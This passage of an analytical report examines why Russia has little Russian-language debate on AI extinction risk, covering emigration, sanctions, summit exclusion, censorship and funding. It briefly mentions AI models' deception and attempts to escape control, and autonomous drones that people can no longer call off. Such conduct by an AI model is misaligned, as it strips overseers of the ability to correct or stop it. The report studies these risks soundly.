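However, the Scopus figures begin in 1996, so they miss the first years after the Soviet collapse. They also leave out anyone who emigrated before publishing, such as a student who went abroad for a doctorate or a child who left with their parents. No known study counts the Russian-born AI researchers who work abroad, and many of them probably left as students or children.

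### Departures after February 2022

In December 2022 the government said that about 100,000 IT specialists had left Russia that year, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Says 100K IT Specialists Have Left Russia This Year* (2022). The true number is uncertain. Evgenia Balabanova and Alyona Lazenkova (2026), in *Внешняя миграция российских IT-специалистов* ("The emigration of Russian IT specialists"), explain that many people who left never cancelled their registration at home, and that others entered their new country as tourists or moved on again.

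Official and industry estimates of the share of IT workers who left range from 4 to 8 per cent. Balabanova and Lazenkova also cite an analysis of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the year after the invasion, 28 per cent of developers in Russia changed or hid the country in their profile, compared with an average of 8 per cent in Eastern Europe. Some of those who hid their location had surely stayed, so 28 per cent is best read as an upper limit.

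Experienced people were more likely to leave. In a survey of 316 IT workers in early 2024, Balabanova and Lazenkova found that 57 per cent of the employees who had left were senior specialists, compared with 29 per cent of those who had stayed. They recruited respondents through Telegram groups about moving abroad, so the sample isn't representative. But the GitHub analysis also found that developers who changed or hid their location had been more active than the rest.

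The simplest count of scientists who left Russia comes from ORCID, a register in which researchers keep their own profiles. *At Least 2.5K Scholars Left Russia Since Ukraine Invasion* (The Moscow Times, 2024) reports that at least 2,500 scholars left in the first two years of the war. About 1,600 had moved to a foreign institution, and the other 900 had dropped their Russian affiliation and listed another country as their residence. *Haemorrhaging brains* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024), by the journalists who made the count, explains that only 20 to 30 per cent of researchers at major universities such as HSE were registered, and that people often wait six to 12 months before updating a profile. The real number is therefore probably much higher.

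*The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025), again using Scopus, estimated that Russia lost about 0.8 per cent of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024, close to the peak in the year 2000. Computer science was again among the most affected fields. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) also found significant emigration after 2022, using a stricter test that counts people as gone only when they have cut every institutional tie with Russia. It compared only scholars who had published from Russia before 2014, which leaves out most young machine-learning researchers.

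The best universities lost far more researchers than the average. T-Invariant found that at least 129 (22 per cent) of the 577 researchers working in five schools of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology at the end of 2021 had emigrated, according to BlackSeaNews' *Четверть ученых попавшего под санкции МФТИ уехала за границу* (2026). Those who left had better research records than those who stayed.

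Some Russian statisticians see no such drain. Revyakin and Kotsemir (2025) of HSE, in *Представленность российской науки в журналах мирового уровня* ("Russian science in world-class journals"), reported that Russia had 338,900 researchers in 2023, only 0.5 per cent fewer than the year before. They also cited official migration data showing that slightly more people with advanced degrees arrived than left in 2022 and 2023. But the migration data would not count emigrants who never cancelled their registration, and the number of researchers stays the same when a university replaces a well-known scientist with a beginner.

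There is no known count of the AI researchers who left Russia, but enough remain to publish at the leading conferences. Skoltech (2026), a technical university in Moscow, reported that its researchers had produced more than 300 papers at top AI conferences since 2020, about a fifth of Russia's contribution. The total combines papers from before and after the invasion, so it does not show how much the field shrank.

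### How many have returned

According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Большинство релокантов вернулись в Россию* (2026), State Duma deputy Oleg Matveychev said on 25 October 2026, without giving data, that about 70 per cent of those who left had come back and were now sitting quietly with their tails between their legs. If the returnees are keeping quiet, as he says, their return would do little to revive any public debate.

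Independent researchers have found far fewer returns. OutRush, a project that surveys Russians who emigrated after the invasion, questioned 8,500 people in more than 100 countries. Mironenko's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* reports that 8 per cent of them returned to Russia between the summer of 2023 and 2024. Of those surveyed, 43 per cent worked in technology.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because many people may have returned before the OutRush period began. The digital ministry says 66,000 of the 100,000 IT specialists came back in 2023. If that is true, and 8 per cent of the rest have returned each year since, nearly three quarters of the original group would be back in Russia by now. Matveychev's figure is possible for IT workers, but only if the ministry's unexplained number is correct.

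New departures may also have offset some of the returns. Meduza's *Russians are leaving again, amid repression, economic strain, Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) describes another wave, driven partly by new laws and rumours of mobilisation.

### How people decided to leave

Of the IT emigrants whom Balabanova and Lazenkova surveyed, 82 per cent said they had not felt safe in Russia and 79 per cent disagreed politically with what was happening there. In the few known accounts by people close to the debate on AI risk, the reasons for leaving are similar.

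Soon after the invasion, members of LessWrong urged Russian readers to leave before the borders closed, in a discussion titled *PSA if you are in Russia probably move out ASAP*. A moderator broke with the site's usual practice and put the news on the front page for the sake of "our russian readers, of which we have a few". One member said that a border guard had taken a friend's phone for almost an hour, and that the friend had paid about $3,000 for a ticket. The borders stayed open, and a later commenter thought the alarm might have cost some Russians a lot of money by rushing them.

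In *Weighing reputational and moral consequences of leaving*, a software engineer in Moscow asked the site around the end of 2023 whether to emigrate. The engineer, in their twenties, felt implicated in the government's actions and worried that staying would damage the reputation of any company they founded. But their family, their few friends and better opportunities to study were in Russia.

Several people replied that a well-paid programmer supports the war through taxes. Another said that someone whose rulers take their money is a victim rather than an accomplice. Someone else thought that staying would hardly affect the engineer's chance of a Western grant for AI safety, unless sanctions stopped the funder from sending money to Russia. The engineer had not mentioned AI risk, so the discussion is better evidence of how Russian readers of LessWrong thought about emigration than of why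 AI safety researchers left.

As protests in Russia dwindled, the human rights activist Viktoria Malyasova decided that building a friendly AI was her best chance of helping Ukraine and freeing her own country. She learned machine learning, read most of the books recommended by MIRI, an American organisation, and was partway through its interviews when the pandemic began and MIRI stopped hiring programmers. She then moved to Germany, apparently in 2021, so that her taxes would no longer support Putin. She was therefore not part of the 2022 wave of emigration, and she had already applied to work for MIRI before it began.

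After the invasion, some effective altruists abroad also discussed helping skilled Russians emigrate, in *Drain Putin's brains*. They asked whether this might weaken the political opposition in Russia. It could also have weakened the country's few groups interested in AI risk.

### Russian speakers in the debate abroad

Five people with supposed Russian connections often appear in English-language discussions of AI risk. Some have much closer ties to Russia than others.

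| Person | Origin | Training and work | Argument about AI risk in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Born in Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod; left for Israel at about five | University of Toronto; co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence | None known |
| Vitalik Buterin | Born in Kolomna, near Moscow; left for Canada at six | Studied at the University of Waterloo; co-founded Ethereum and has funded work on existential risk | None known, though he condemned the invasion in Russian |
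| Roman Yampolskiy | From Latvia | University at Buffalo; professor at the University of Louisville | No major work known |
| Victoria Krakovna | Birthplace uncertain | University of Toronto and Harvard; Google DeepMind, and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | None known |
| Mikhail Samin | Active in Moscow politics as an adult | Runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute | Promoted books in Russian, but argues mostly in English |

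Sutskever and Buterin left Russia too young to join any debate there, Yampolskiy is Latvian, and there is too little evidence to call Krakovna Russian. Any of the four may have given an interview in Russian. If Sutskever's parents had stayed in Gorky, he might never have worked on neural networks, let alone warned Russians about them.

Samin is the only one of the five whom Russia clearly lost as an adult. He had founded a music-recognition company and donated more than $60,000 to MIRI, and the police had detained him over his political activity. He does not say when he left. He had money, organising experience and a strong belief in the danger, and no one is known to have taken over his role in Russia.

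### Whether the debate continued in Russian

Other Russian-language debates have survived emigration. According to a blog of the Kennan Institute, an American centre for research on Russia and its neighbours, independent journalists and commentators who moved to YouTube created a space for discussion that reached millions of Russians. Meyer, Busygina and colleagues (2026) write in *Exile and Diaspora* that scholars generally consider this wave of emigrants unusually active in civic and political life. Such people might be expected to start a Russian-language seminar or channel about AI risk if they thought the subject urgent.

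No such émigré seminar or channel is known. LessWrong.ru kept publishing translations after the invasion, but it is unclear where its volunteers live. The clearest example of an emigrant arguing about AI in Russian is Elena Bunina, who ran Yandex's Russian business until 2022 and then moved to Israel. She argued against a pause in comments to T-Invariant.

There is more evidence that people switched to English. Samin and Sasha Berezhnoi now address international audiences. But Turchin had switched by 2019, so the shift began well before the war, probably because readers, colleagues and funders were easier to find in English. Some counterexamples could be hidden on Telegram, though an émigré channel with many readers would probably have attracted attention by now.

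Emigration could still have mattered, because the groups were so small. Suppose a city's meetings depended on three organisers, each with the same 22 per cent chance of emigrating as the researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. The chance that all three stay is about 47 per cent (0.78 cubed), so the group would more likely than not lose at least one. Kocherga was already weak and did not survive Matyukhin's departure.

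Emigration therefore explains the loss of particular organisers after 2022 much better than it explains why nobody replaced them, or why the debate was already small before then. The Moscow meetings began in 2012 with five people, and Russia still has far more people than that who could start them again.

Concern about AI can also be a reason to emigrate. In 2016, some of Kocherga's effective altruists already hoped to move abroad to work on AI safety. Malyasova was applying to MIRI before the pandemic. Even without a war, someone in Moscow who wanted to work full time on the danger from AI would probably have had to leave. Samin's books may also lead people to emigrate, since an olympiad medallist who is persuaded by them can find a job in the field much more easily in London or California than in Russia.

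## Sanctions, isolation and the priorities of a country at war

Anyone who stayed in Moscow and wanted to work on AI risk after February 2022 found it harder to study with foreign specialists or get money from abroad, because foreign universities, suppliers and banks were cutting their ties with Russia. The war also gave people in Russia more immediate things to worry about.

If isolation was the main cause of the lack of debate, Russians with foreign contacts should have argued about extinction while they had those contacts and stopped when they lost them. If instead the war drew attention away from the subject, interest should have fallen after the invasion even among people who needed nothing from abroad.

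### MIT and Skoltech

The best-known academic break came on 25 February 2022, the second day of the invasion, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told Skoltech, the technical university in Moscow, that it was ending their partnership. MIT had worked with the Russian government since October 2011 to create the university. Times Higher Education's *MIT ends Skoltech partnership over Ukraine war* (2022) quotes MIT calling the step "a rejection of the actions of the Russian government in Ukraine". According to AP's *MIT severs ties with Russian school after Ukraine invasion*, the decision affected 21 faculty members and 38 students and researchers at MIT, and Skoltech counted nine joint projects.

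Skoltech expressed regret in its *Statement concerning annulment of cooperation with MIT* (2022) and said that MIT had contributed significantly to its development. Fierce Network's *U.S. Universities Exit Academic Partnerships with Russia over Ukraine War* reports that several other American universities soon announced plans to cut their Russian ties. These breaks were between institutions, and MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, wrote in *Responding to the tragedy in Ukraine* (2022) that the university had been in touch with its Russian students to offer support.

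A partnership like this could have helped the debate on extinction. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, teaches at MIT, and a visiting student from Moscow might have gone to one of his talks or met people who worked on alignment. Students are more likely to take up an unfashionable subject when a supervisor takes it seriously and can suggest a first project than after reading one paper.

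But the partnership lasted more than ten years and is not known to have produced any group working on loss of control over AI, and none of the nine projects is known to have dealt with the subject. Skoltech had unusually good access to one of the world's leading universities when Bostrom's and Tegmark's books appeared, so if contact alone could start a Russian debate, Skoltech is one of the places where it should have started.

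### Chips, models, payments and travel

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia on the day of the invasion, and Nvidia, the main maker of chips for training AI, stopped selling there within weeks. Amazon's cloud division, which rents out computing power, stopped accepting new Russian customers in March 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it did not open the service to users in Russia.

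These limits badly hurt Russian AI developers but matter much less to people debating extinction. Turchin wrote his books without a supercomputer, and philosophers don't need one either. Even technical researchers can study how training goes wrong in small models, or in the open models that Chinese companies let anyone download.

A shortage of chips could still affect the debate indirectly. The Western executives who signed the extinction statement had reason to think their own companies might build the dangerous system. An engineer in Moscow without enough chips to train a leading model has less reason to feel responsible for what such a model might do. Without official access to the most capable Western models, Russian researchers also find it harder to test them for deception or attempts to escape control, and have to rely on what the developers publish.

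Sanctions could do more damage to funding for work on extinction risk than to funding for AI research in general. Sber, the state and Russian technology companies pay for most AI research in Russia, and sanctions on foreign transfers do not stop them. Work on existential risk everywhere depends on a few donors outside Russia, and no Russian donor is known to have taken their place. In 2022 the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Sber and Skoltech, which generally prohibit Americans from dealing with them. A Californian funder who wanted to support a Skoltech researcher would therefore need a licence or some other lawful arrangement, and many small foundations would not think one grant worth the trouble.

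Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, so cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad. A student in Novosibirsk could no longer use one to book a room near a summer school in London, or to pay for an online course. Travel also became harder because the European Union, Britain and the United States closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. Many people enter the field through short fellowships and workshops. A determined person could still attend one by flying through Istanbul and borrowing a friend's foreign card, but someone who is only curious may not go to that much trouble.

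Some technical contact continued through conferences. Russia lost a large meeting when the International Mathematical Union moved its 2022 congress from St Petersburg to the internet, but Russian researchers kept publishing at the leading AI conferences. Skoltech has counted hundreds of their papers since 2020. Subjects that depend on informal conversation probably suffered more, though nobody has measured this.

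Only one AI safety grant to a Russian is known to have fallen through because of sanctions. There may be others, but Western money was scarce in Moscow even when banks could send it freely, as Kocherga's organisers had found, so sanctions cut off little funding.

### Russia's absence from the first AI safety summits

Governments began meeting about the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and mentioned control problems related to alignment. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China and Ukraine among the participants, but not Russia.

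Britain apparently did not invite Russia to the Bletchley summit. The summit commissioned a survey of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report, and the governments behind it set up an advisory panel with a nominee from each of the 30 countries invited to Bletchley. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page lists all 30, and Russia is not among them. The list includes Australia and the Philippines, which had not chosen a nominee by July 2025, so being slow to nominate did not keep a country off it.

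No British official is known to have explained why Britain left Russia out, but the war is a likelier reason than Russia's standing in AI. When Britain invited China, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. That argument did not apply to Russia, which was not a leading nation in AI, but neither were Rwanda, Kenya and Chile, and Britain invited them.

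The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 20 governments that took part in the May 2024 summit, and Russia is again not among them. People from more than 100 countries went to the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), but it is unclear whether France invited Russia. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) also does not list Russia among the countries and organisations that nominated advisers.

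This exclusion could have reduced discussion inside the Russian state. Before an official attends a summit on loss of control, a ministry has to prepare a briefing and may consult a few scientists. Nominating an adviser to an international report gives at least one scientist a reason to read the evidence on loss of control, and the advisers were supposed to promote the findings at home. Russian officials had no such task in 2023 and 2024. The exclusion affected the public less, because the declaration was free to read and Interfax's *Ukraine signs Bletchley Declaration on safe use of AI* told Russian subscribers about it the day after Ukraine signed.

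### Russia's return through New Delhi and the United Nations

By 2026, Russia was much less isolated from these discussions. Devdiscourse's *Strategic Alliances* (2026) reported that Maxim Oreshkin, an aide to Putin, was due to lead a delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February to discuss sovereign AI and cooperation in BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes Russia, China, India and Brazil. Anna Abramova, who runs the AI centre at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, took part in the summit. The centre's *Anna Abramova Takes Part in the International India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes a discussion there of science in AI governance, at which the UN secretary-general spoke.

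Russia endorsed the summit's declaration alongside the United States, Britain and China, Oneindia (2026) reported. The declaration was about sharing the benefits of AI fairly as well as making it secure, and it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). By the time Russia joined, the summits had moved some way from the fears that led Britain to start them.

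That month the UN General Assembly also appointed an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which will annually review the evidence on the technology's opportunities and risks. One of its 40 members is Andrey Neznamov of Sber, who chairs the commission for the Russian industry's ethics code. The UN's *Panel Members* names Yoshua Bengio as one of the panel's two chairs, so Neznamov will work until 2029 with one of the scientists who have done most to publicise the danger that AI could cause human extinction.

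Ukraine abstained in the vote and objected that the Russian nominee, who was appointed, had links with a state bank that might create a conflict of interest. The United States voted against the whole list and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

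| Meeting or body | Date | Russia's place |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | Absent, apparently not invited |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | Not on the list of governments |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | Unclear |
| International AI Safety Report | Second edition, February 2026 | No listed nominee |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration |
| UN scientific panel | From February 2026 | One of 40 members |
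| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Sent a delegation |

Russian diplomats had planned for this. Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025) describes a Foreign Ministry meeting where participants paid special attention to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, a new annual UN meeting on AI. The legal news agency RAPSI reported that Russia's delegation to the first Dialogue, in Geneva, included Elina Sidorenko, a MGIMO professor who sits on the presidential human rights council.

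In November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Govorit Moskva named China, India and Brazil among the supporters. The resolution has 13 points. It requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system and does not cover military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to Kommersant.

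Western governments objected in particular to the principle of open exchange of technology, CNews reported. People who fear extinction have reasons both to support and to oppose that principle. Sharing models lets outside scientists study them, including those in countries that cannot train their own. But once many people have copies of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them all. None of the news reports on the resolution mentions loss of control or superintelligence, though the reporters may have missed a clause on either.

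If exclusion has kept the subject out of official Russian discussion, these new contacts should gradually bring it in. There is little sign of that so far, but the panel is less than a year old. Russian researchers could also learn about the danger from non-Western colleagues. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's nominee to the panel that advises Bengio's report, signed the extinction statement, and Western sanctions don't stop a Russian university from inviting him to speak.

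### What the war made urgent

For many Russians, the most visible dangerous AI is now a weapon. Both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so developers on both sides have written software that keeps the drone on its target after the link fails. Nobody can then call off the attack. This is a small, literal case of people losing the ability to correct a machine, and the war gives engineers an incentive to create it.

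Official discussion of control over AI often concerns weapons. In September 2026, Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy permanent representative to the UN, told the Security Council that a group of government experts in Geneva had just agreed on a report about lethal autonomous weapons. According to RAPSI's summary of his speech, he said the report included a working definition, shared views on how the laws of war apply, and ways to keep such weapons under human control. He listed several methods himself, including limiting the types of target, the area and the length of an operation, and being able to intervene and switch a system off in time.

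Most of these limits suit a weapon because its makers know roughly what it will do and where. An agent that works over the internet has no fixed area of operation, and its owners may want it to run for months. Switching the system off in time would matter in both cases, but Repkin was discussing machines that malfunction or hit the wrong people, and that is a serious problem even without superintelligence. A diplomat or engineer in wartime Russia can therefore spend a whole career on AI safety without considering whether AI could cause human extinction.

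AI research also competes with the war for state money. The Kremlin allocated 5.2 billion roubles, then about $57 million, to AI research for 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators* (2023), an opinion article. That year's budget set aside roughly 10.8 trillion roubles for defence, about 2,000 times as much. With so little for AI research, officials would probably have put building better models ahead of studying a danger they considered speculative. But Sber was spending many times the state's allocation on AI and could easily have paid for a safety group, so a shortage of money explains the lack of state programmes better than it explains Sber's choices.

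Nuclear war competes more directly for the attention of people who worry about human survival. Three days after the invasion began, Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto special alert. Russians already inclined to think about the end of the world then had a much more immediate reason to do so, because the weapons existed and the people who could use them were known. Turchin's last known newsletter was mostly about this kind of danger.

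However, nuclear weapons were the top concern in Russia well before 2022. Malinetsky and his colleagues already feared them most in 2020, and the war reinforced that priority. Fear of nuclear war also does not have to displace fear of AI, since the extinction statement mentioned both.

### Suspicion of calls to slow down

War and sanctions could also make Russians distrust the warning because it comes from the West. After the West has cut off chips, software and payments, an American proposal to limit AI may look like another way to keep Russia behind. Russian diplomats do talk this way. Repkin told the Security Council that Western countries wanted to consolidate their superiority in AI and might impose a self-interested approach on everyone else. He considered it counterproductive to discuss AI only in terms of its risks. According to Kommersant, his colleague Dmitry Chumakov said the countries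 behind Russia's resolution wanted a digital future "without the diktat of a number of countries and corporations".

Neither man was talking about a pause. The Russian commentators who rejected one in 2023 suspected commercial or personal motives, or doubted that it would work. It is a reasonable guess that officials would accuse campaigners for a pause of wanting to keep Russia behind, but no Russian author discussed here has explicitly done so. Gref's warning about losing the race comes close, but he did not accuse anyone of trying to hold Russia back.

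It would also have been a poor objection to the 2023 letter, which applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. Sber had not yet released GigaChat, so Russian developers could have kept working while the leading American laboratories paused. A similar pause in 2026 could help Russia too. Gref thinks Russia is six to eight months behind China, so if Chinese laboratories stopped for six months and Russian ones continued up to the same limit, Russia could close most of the gap.

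A permanent ban on superintelligence would let Russia catch up to the permitted level but never overtake anyone. That would be hard to accept for Vladimir Putin, who has said that the leader in AI will rule the world. Enforcement would also probably rely on control of advanced chips, most of which come from companies in the United States and its allies. Those governments already deny the chips to Russia, and a Russian negotiator could fairly ask whether they would apply the rules equally to their own companies.

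The Soviet Union accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as one of five countries allowed to keep their nuclear weapons, while most others promised not to build any. A treaty on AI would put Russia in much the same position as the countries without bombs, unless the leading countries also gave something up. The prohibition proposed in 2025 would at least bind everybody, including the American companies furthest ahead, and a government that feared permanent American superiority might see an advantage in that.

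### Activity before and after February 2022

The evidence from timing is mixed on whether the war explains why there is so little debate. Turchin's newsletter and Kocherga both seem to have faded out soon after the invasion, but both were already in decline.

Writing on the subject did not decline in the same way. Semenov's survey and the St Petersburg forum's session on the singularity date from 2023, and Belobragina's paper from 2025. Volunteers kept translating, and Samin began giving away his remaining books about nine months after the invasion. These examples come from an incomplete search, but they suggest that the war did not end discussion of it.

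Russian discussion of AI risk might have grown much faster without the war, because ChatGPT appeared nine months after the invasion and made people everywhere more interested in AI. Measuring the share of Russian articles on AI that mention loss of control, month by month from 2020, would help to separate the effect of the war from that of ChatGPT. If the share dropped in March 2022 and recovered after November, the war probably displaced the subject for a while. If it was low and steady until ChatGPT, the war made little difference.

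Isolation has a similar weakness as an explanation, because the ideas still reached Russia. Scientific papers remained free to download, sometimes through a VPN, and Russian translations of the main books were already in shops and libraries. The most likely losses were of people and money. A student might have missed the chance to spend a term with a specialist, for example, or an organiser might have been unable to receive a salary from abroad. Such losses may explain why nobody rebuilt Kocherga after 2022, but not why its effective altruist meetings had drawn so few people when borders were open and bank cards worked.

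## Explanations older than the war, and comparisons that test them all

The Moscow meetings were small even when money and people could cross the border freely, so at least part of the cause must predate 2022. The Russians best able to follow the debate may read it in English. Russia has no laboratory near the front of the field. The subject reached the country through transhumanists rather than universities, and little money or organising talent went into it. Most of these suspected causes exist in other countries too, so we can compare Russia with countries that had only some of them.

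### Specialists who read English

A LessWrong member who wanted to write about AI safety for Russian speakers asked other members for advice. One commenter, who had translated Yudkowsky's essays into Slovak, warned that there might be almost nobody who could debate AI safety but couldn't read English. A few people had shared the Slovak translation on social networks, but the people who came to local meetings had all found the community online, and none had read the translation. Another commenter recalled that most students at their university, especially the most productive, read English well enough. Turchin had said much the same of his Russian friends.

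This account of specialists is convincing. A researcher who wants criticism from people working on alignment will get more of it in English, whatever the laws at home. Maxim Gromov, a Russian AI developer in Tashkent, discussed the risks to human survival on an English-language podcast, Project Save the World's *Expecting Superintelligence* (2025). When people like Gromov argue about extinction in English, they add nothing to the Russian-language debate.

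This explanation is less convincing about the public. A dispute over whether a country should stop building powerful AI needs officials, teachers and voters, and most Russians don't follow arguments on American forums. A third commenter pointed out that people with good English may still prefer their own language when reading for pleasure. The success of the Russian Harry Potter translation suggests this is right. The member who had asked for advice was not put off, and later translated the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into Russian, breaking up its long sentences.

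### No laboratory whose staff could warn

Many of the warnings that drew the most attention in 2026 came from people who build the systems they fear. In September, Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. InternetUA reported that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Mary Phuong of Google told viewers to treat her words critically because a laboratory was paying her. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most powerful models. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea, according to Govorit Moskva.

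Nobody in Russia can speak with that kind of authority. An engineer could resign from Sber in protest, but by Gref's account Russian models are months behind China's, so the engineer would mostly be warning about systems built by others. The resignation would also be less newsworthy than Coxon's departure from Anthropic.

The subject can therefore look like a branch of American studies. M. Sokolova, who wrote *Scientists for the Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, works at the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for US and Canadian studies. The paper describes how Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and others came into conflict with technology corporations when they tried to tell the public about the risks.

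However, the English-language debate is older than the laboratories. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence a decade before DeepMind opened in 2010, and Bostrom published his book the year before OpenAI was founded. Neither needed a job at an AI company to do this. Russia's lack of a laboratory explains well why it had no equivalent of the warnings of 2023 and 2026, but does little to explain why Turchin had so few Russian colleagues in 2008.

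### Money, volunteers and a 13 per cent tax

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The spending helped people interested in the subject find jobs in laboratories, universities, think tanks and the American government. Money can also buy an audience. The videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million.

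Russian organisers had nothing on this scale, though some wealthy Russians sympathised. In October 2018 EA Russia, a small national group, set out its resources and intentions in *Plans and Goals*. It said that a cybersecurity billionaire had sponsored the translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and written a foreword. The description fits Eugene Kaspersky, though the group didn't name him. The group also knew professional poker players who cared about existential risk, and expected to secure at least $250,000 in matching donations for a fundraising drive among players. Matyukhin wanted an extra $2,000 a month for Kocherga, which $250,000 would have covered for more than ten years.

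However, the drive was meant to support an international charity programme, and at least one Russian poker player had already given substantially to MIRI in California. Russian donors who cared about the subject had the same reason as anyone else to give to the best-known organisations, which were abroad. Money was therefore short in Moscow partly because there were too few Russian projects that donors wanted to fund.

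People were even scarcer, and EA Russia relied on five to seven committed organisers in Moscow and St Petersburg. By the end of 2019, they planned to hold weekly discussions, monthly university lectures, retreats, weekend courses, a lecture tour and an international conference with prominent foreign speakers. They wanted to track their "bus factor", a programmers' term for how many people a project could lose before it stopped working. An earlier team, which Matyukhin joined in 2016, had failed partly because its members lacked organisational capacity.

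The organisers blamed low salaries and the unpopularity of student unions and activism in Russia. They also considered Russia's legal restrictions on non-profit organisations similar to China's, and had decided to operate as a business, which meant paying 13 per cent tax on grants from the wider movement.

This is better evidence of censorship's indirect effects than Matyukhin's remark about non-profits, because the group had acted on its concern. It also shows that those effects were limited in 2018, when the law made organised work more expensive but did not prevent it. So the shortage of money was partly connected to politics even before the war.

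### A subject from outside the universities

Matyukhin once offered several guesses about why transhumanism had found a following in Russia. Two were the Soviet belief that people could build a future quite unlike the present, and the influence of Russian cosmism, a movement with nineteenth-century roots whose thinkers hoped that science would defeat death and take humanity into space. He also thought the reason might have been the few people who started KrioRus and the Russian Transhumanist Movement. Any of these may have helped Russians to start discussing extinction early, but the people involved mostly met in clubs and ran their own projects.

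In English-speaking countries, professors took up the subject, including Bostrom, who had an institute at Oxford, and Russell, who taught at Berkeley. Unlike a club, which has to keep finding volunteers, a professor can supervise dissertations and teach the same course every year.

People from the two worlds did meet in Russia. In 2018, before an August summer school on AI safety in Prague, a representative of the Russian effective altruists interviewed Ash Vardanian, who had left physics to build computing infrastructure for AI. They spoke at a LessWrong meeting on the ITMO University campus in St Petersburg, and someone later posted the recording on VK. Conversations like this are hard to find in Russian now, and even this one was arranged by a club and was not part of any course.

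Misha, one of EA Russia's organisers, planned to study technical AI safety for about four months. He then intended to give talks at a machine-learning seminar at Yandex, teach at mathematics camps and start a weekly reading group for competition winners at a leading AI institution. It isn't clear how much of this happened.

The group intended to present AI safety as a technical problem and leave existential risk for later, one-to-one conversations. It took this approach from Brian Tse, who had written recommendations for cautious outreach in China. The organisers also thought mass publicity was a bad way to spread complicated ideas. Both positions made sense for recruiting researchers, but even complete success would have produced little public argument about extinction. Some of the silence was therefore a deliberate choice by the people most worried about the danger.

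They were optimistic that Russian researchers did not see AI safety as a philosophical or anti-technology subject, or at least had not said so publicly. If they were right, the field's transhumanist origins had not yet ruined its reputation among scientists. But they were hoping to recruit those scientists, and the sceptical comments of later years suggest that recruiting them would be harder now.

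### Before and after the invasion

If emigration, sanctions or the war were the main cause, activity should have fallen sharply after February 2022. Censorship could have caused a similar fall, or a slower decline as the laws tightened from 2012. The older causes would have kept activity low throughout.

The result depends on what we count. In 2018 St Petersburg had AI safety meetings and weekly effective altruist discussions, and Kocherga ran a busy programme in Moscow. No comparable groups are known in 2026, though Kocherga was already in decline before the invasion.

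Papers by Semenov, Belobragina, and Grinin and colleagues show that writing continued, and amateurs have joined in. *How AI Could Actually Destroy Humanity (2026)*, an essay on the self-publishing site proza.ru, argues that an AI system is dangerous because it cannot criticise the method it chooses for a task. Its author thinks this corrects the common fear of a machine that wants people dead. Bostrom and Russell had already argued something close to this, and the author may not have known that the argument was standard.

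The causes connected with 2022 can therefore explain the loss of organised groups, but not why there were only five to seven organisers before then. The older causes fit the small numbers before and after 2022, but they stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain why the meetings stopped.

### Outlets that no Russian censor edits

Russian-language outlets abroad offer a more direct test of whether censorship explains the lack of debate. Journalists there should argue about extinction more than those in Russia if editors in Russia avoid the subject for fear of the state, or if emigration moved the debate abroad. If few Russian speakers write about the subject for reasons older than the war, outlets abroad should cover it about as little as those in Russia. The same should hold if coverage of the war leaves little room for the subject, because the war dominates the exile press too.

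Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 lets us compare how two outlets covered the same story. Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, reported on 9 September that Anthropic employees thought AI might destroy people in the coming years. Its subheading added that the probability was at least above zero. Argumenty Nedeli, in Moscow, reported on 12 September that humanity could perish within four years. Both outlets relayed a foreign warning. The Moscow headline writers were at least as alarmed as Radio Svoboda, referring to "ever more threatening forecasts".

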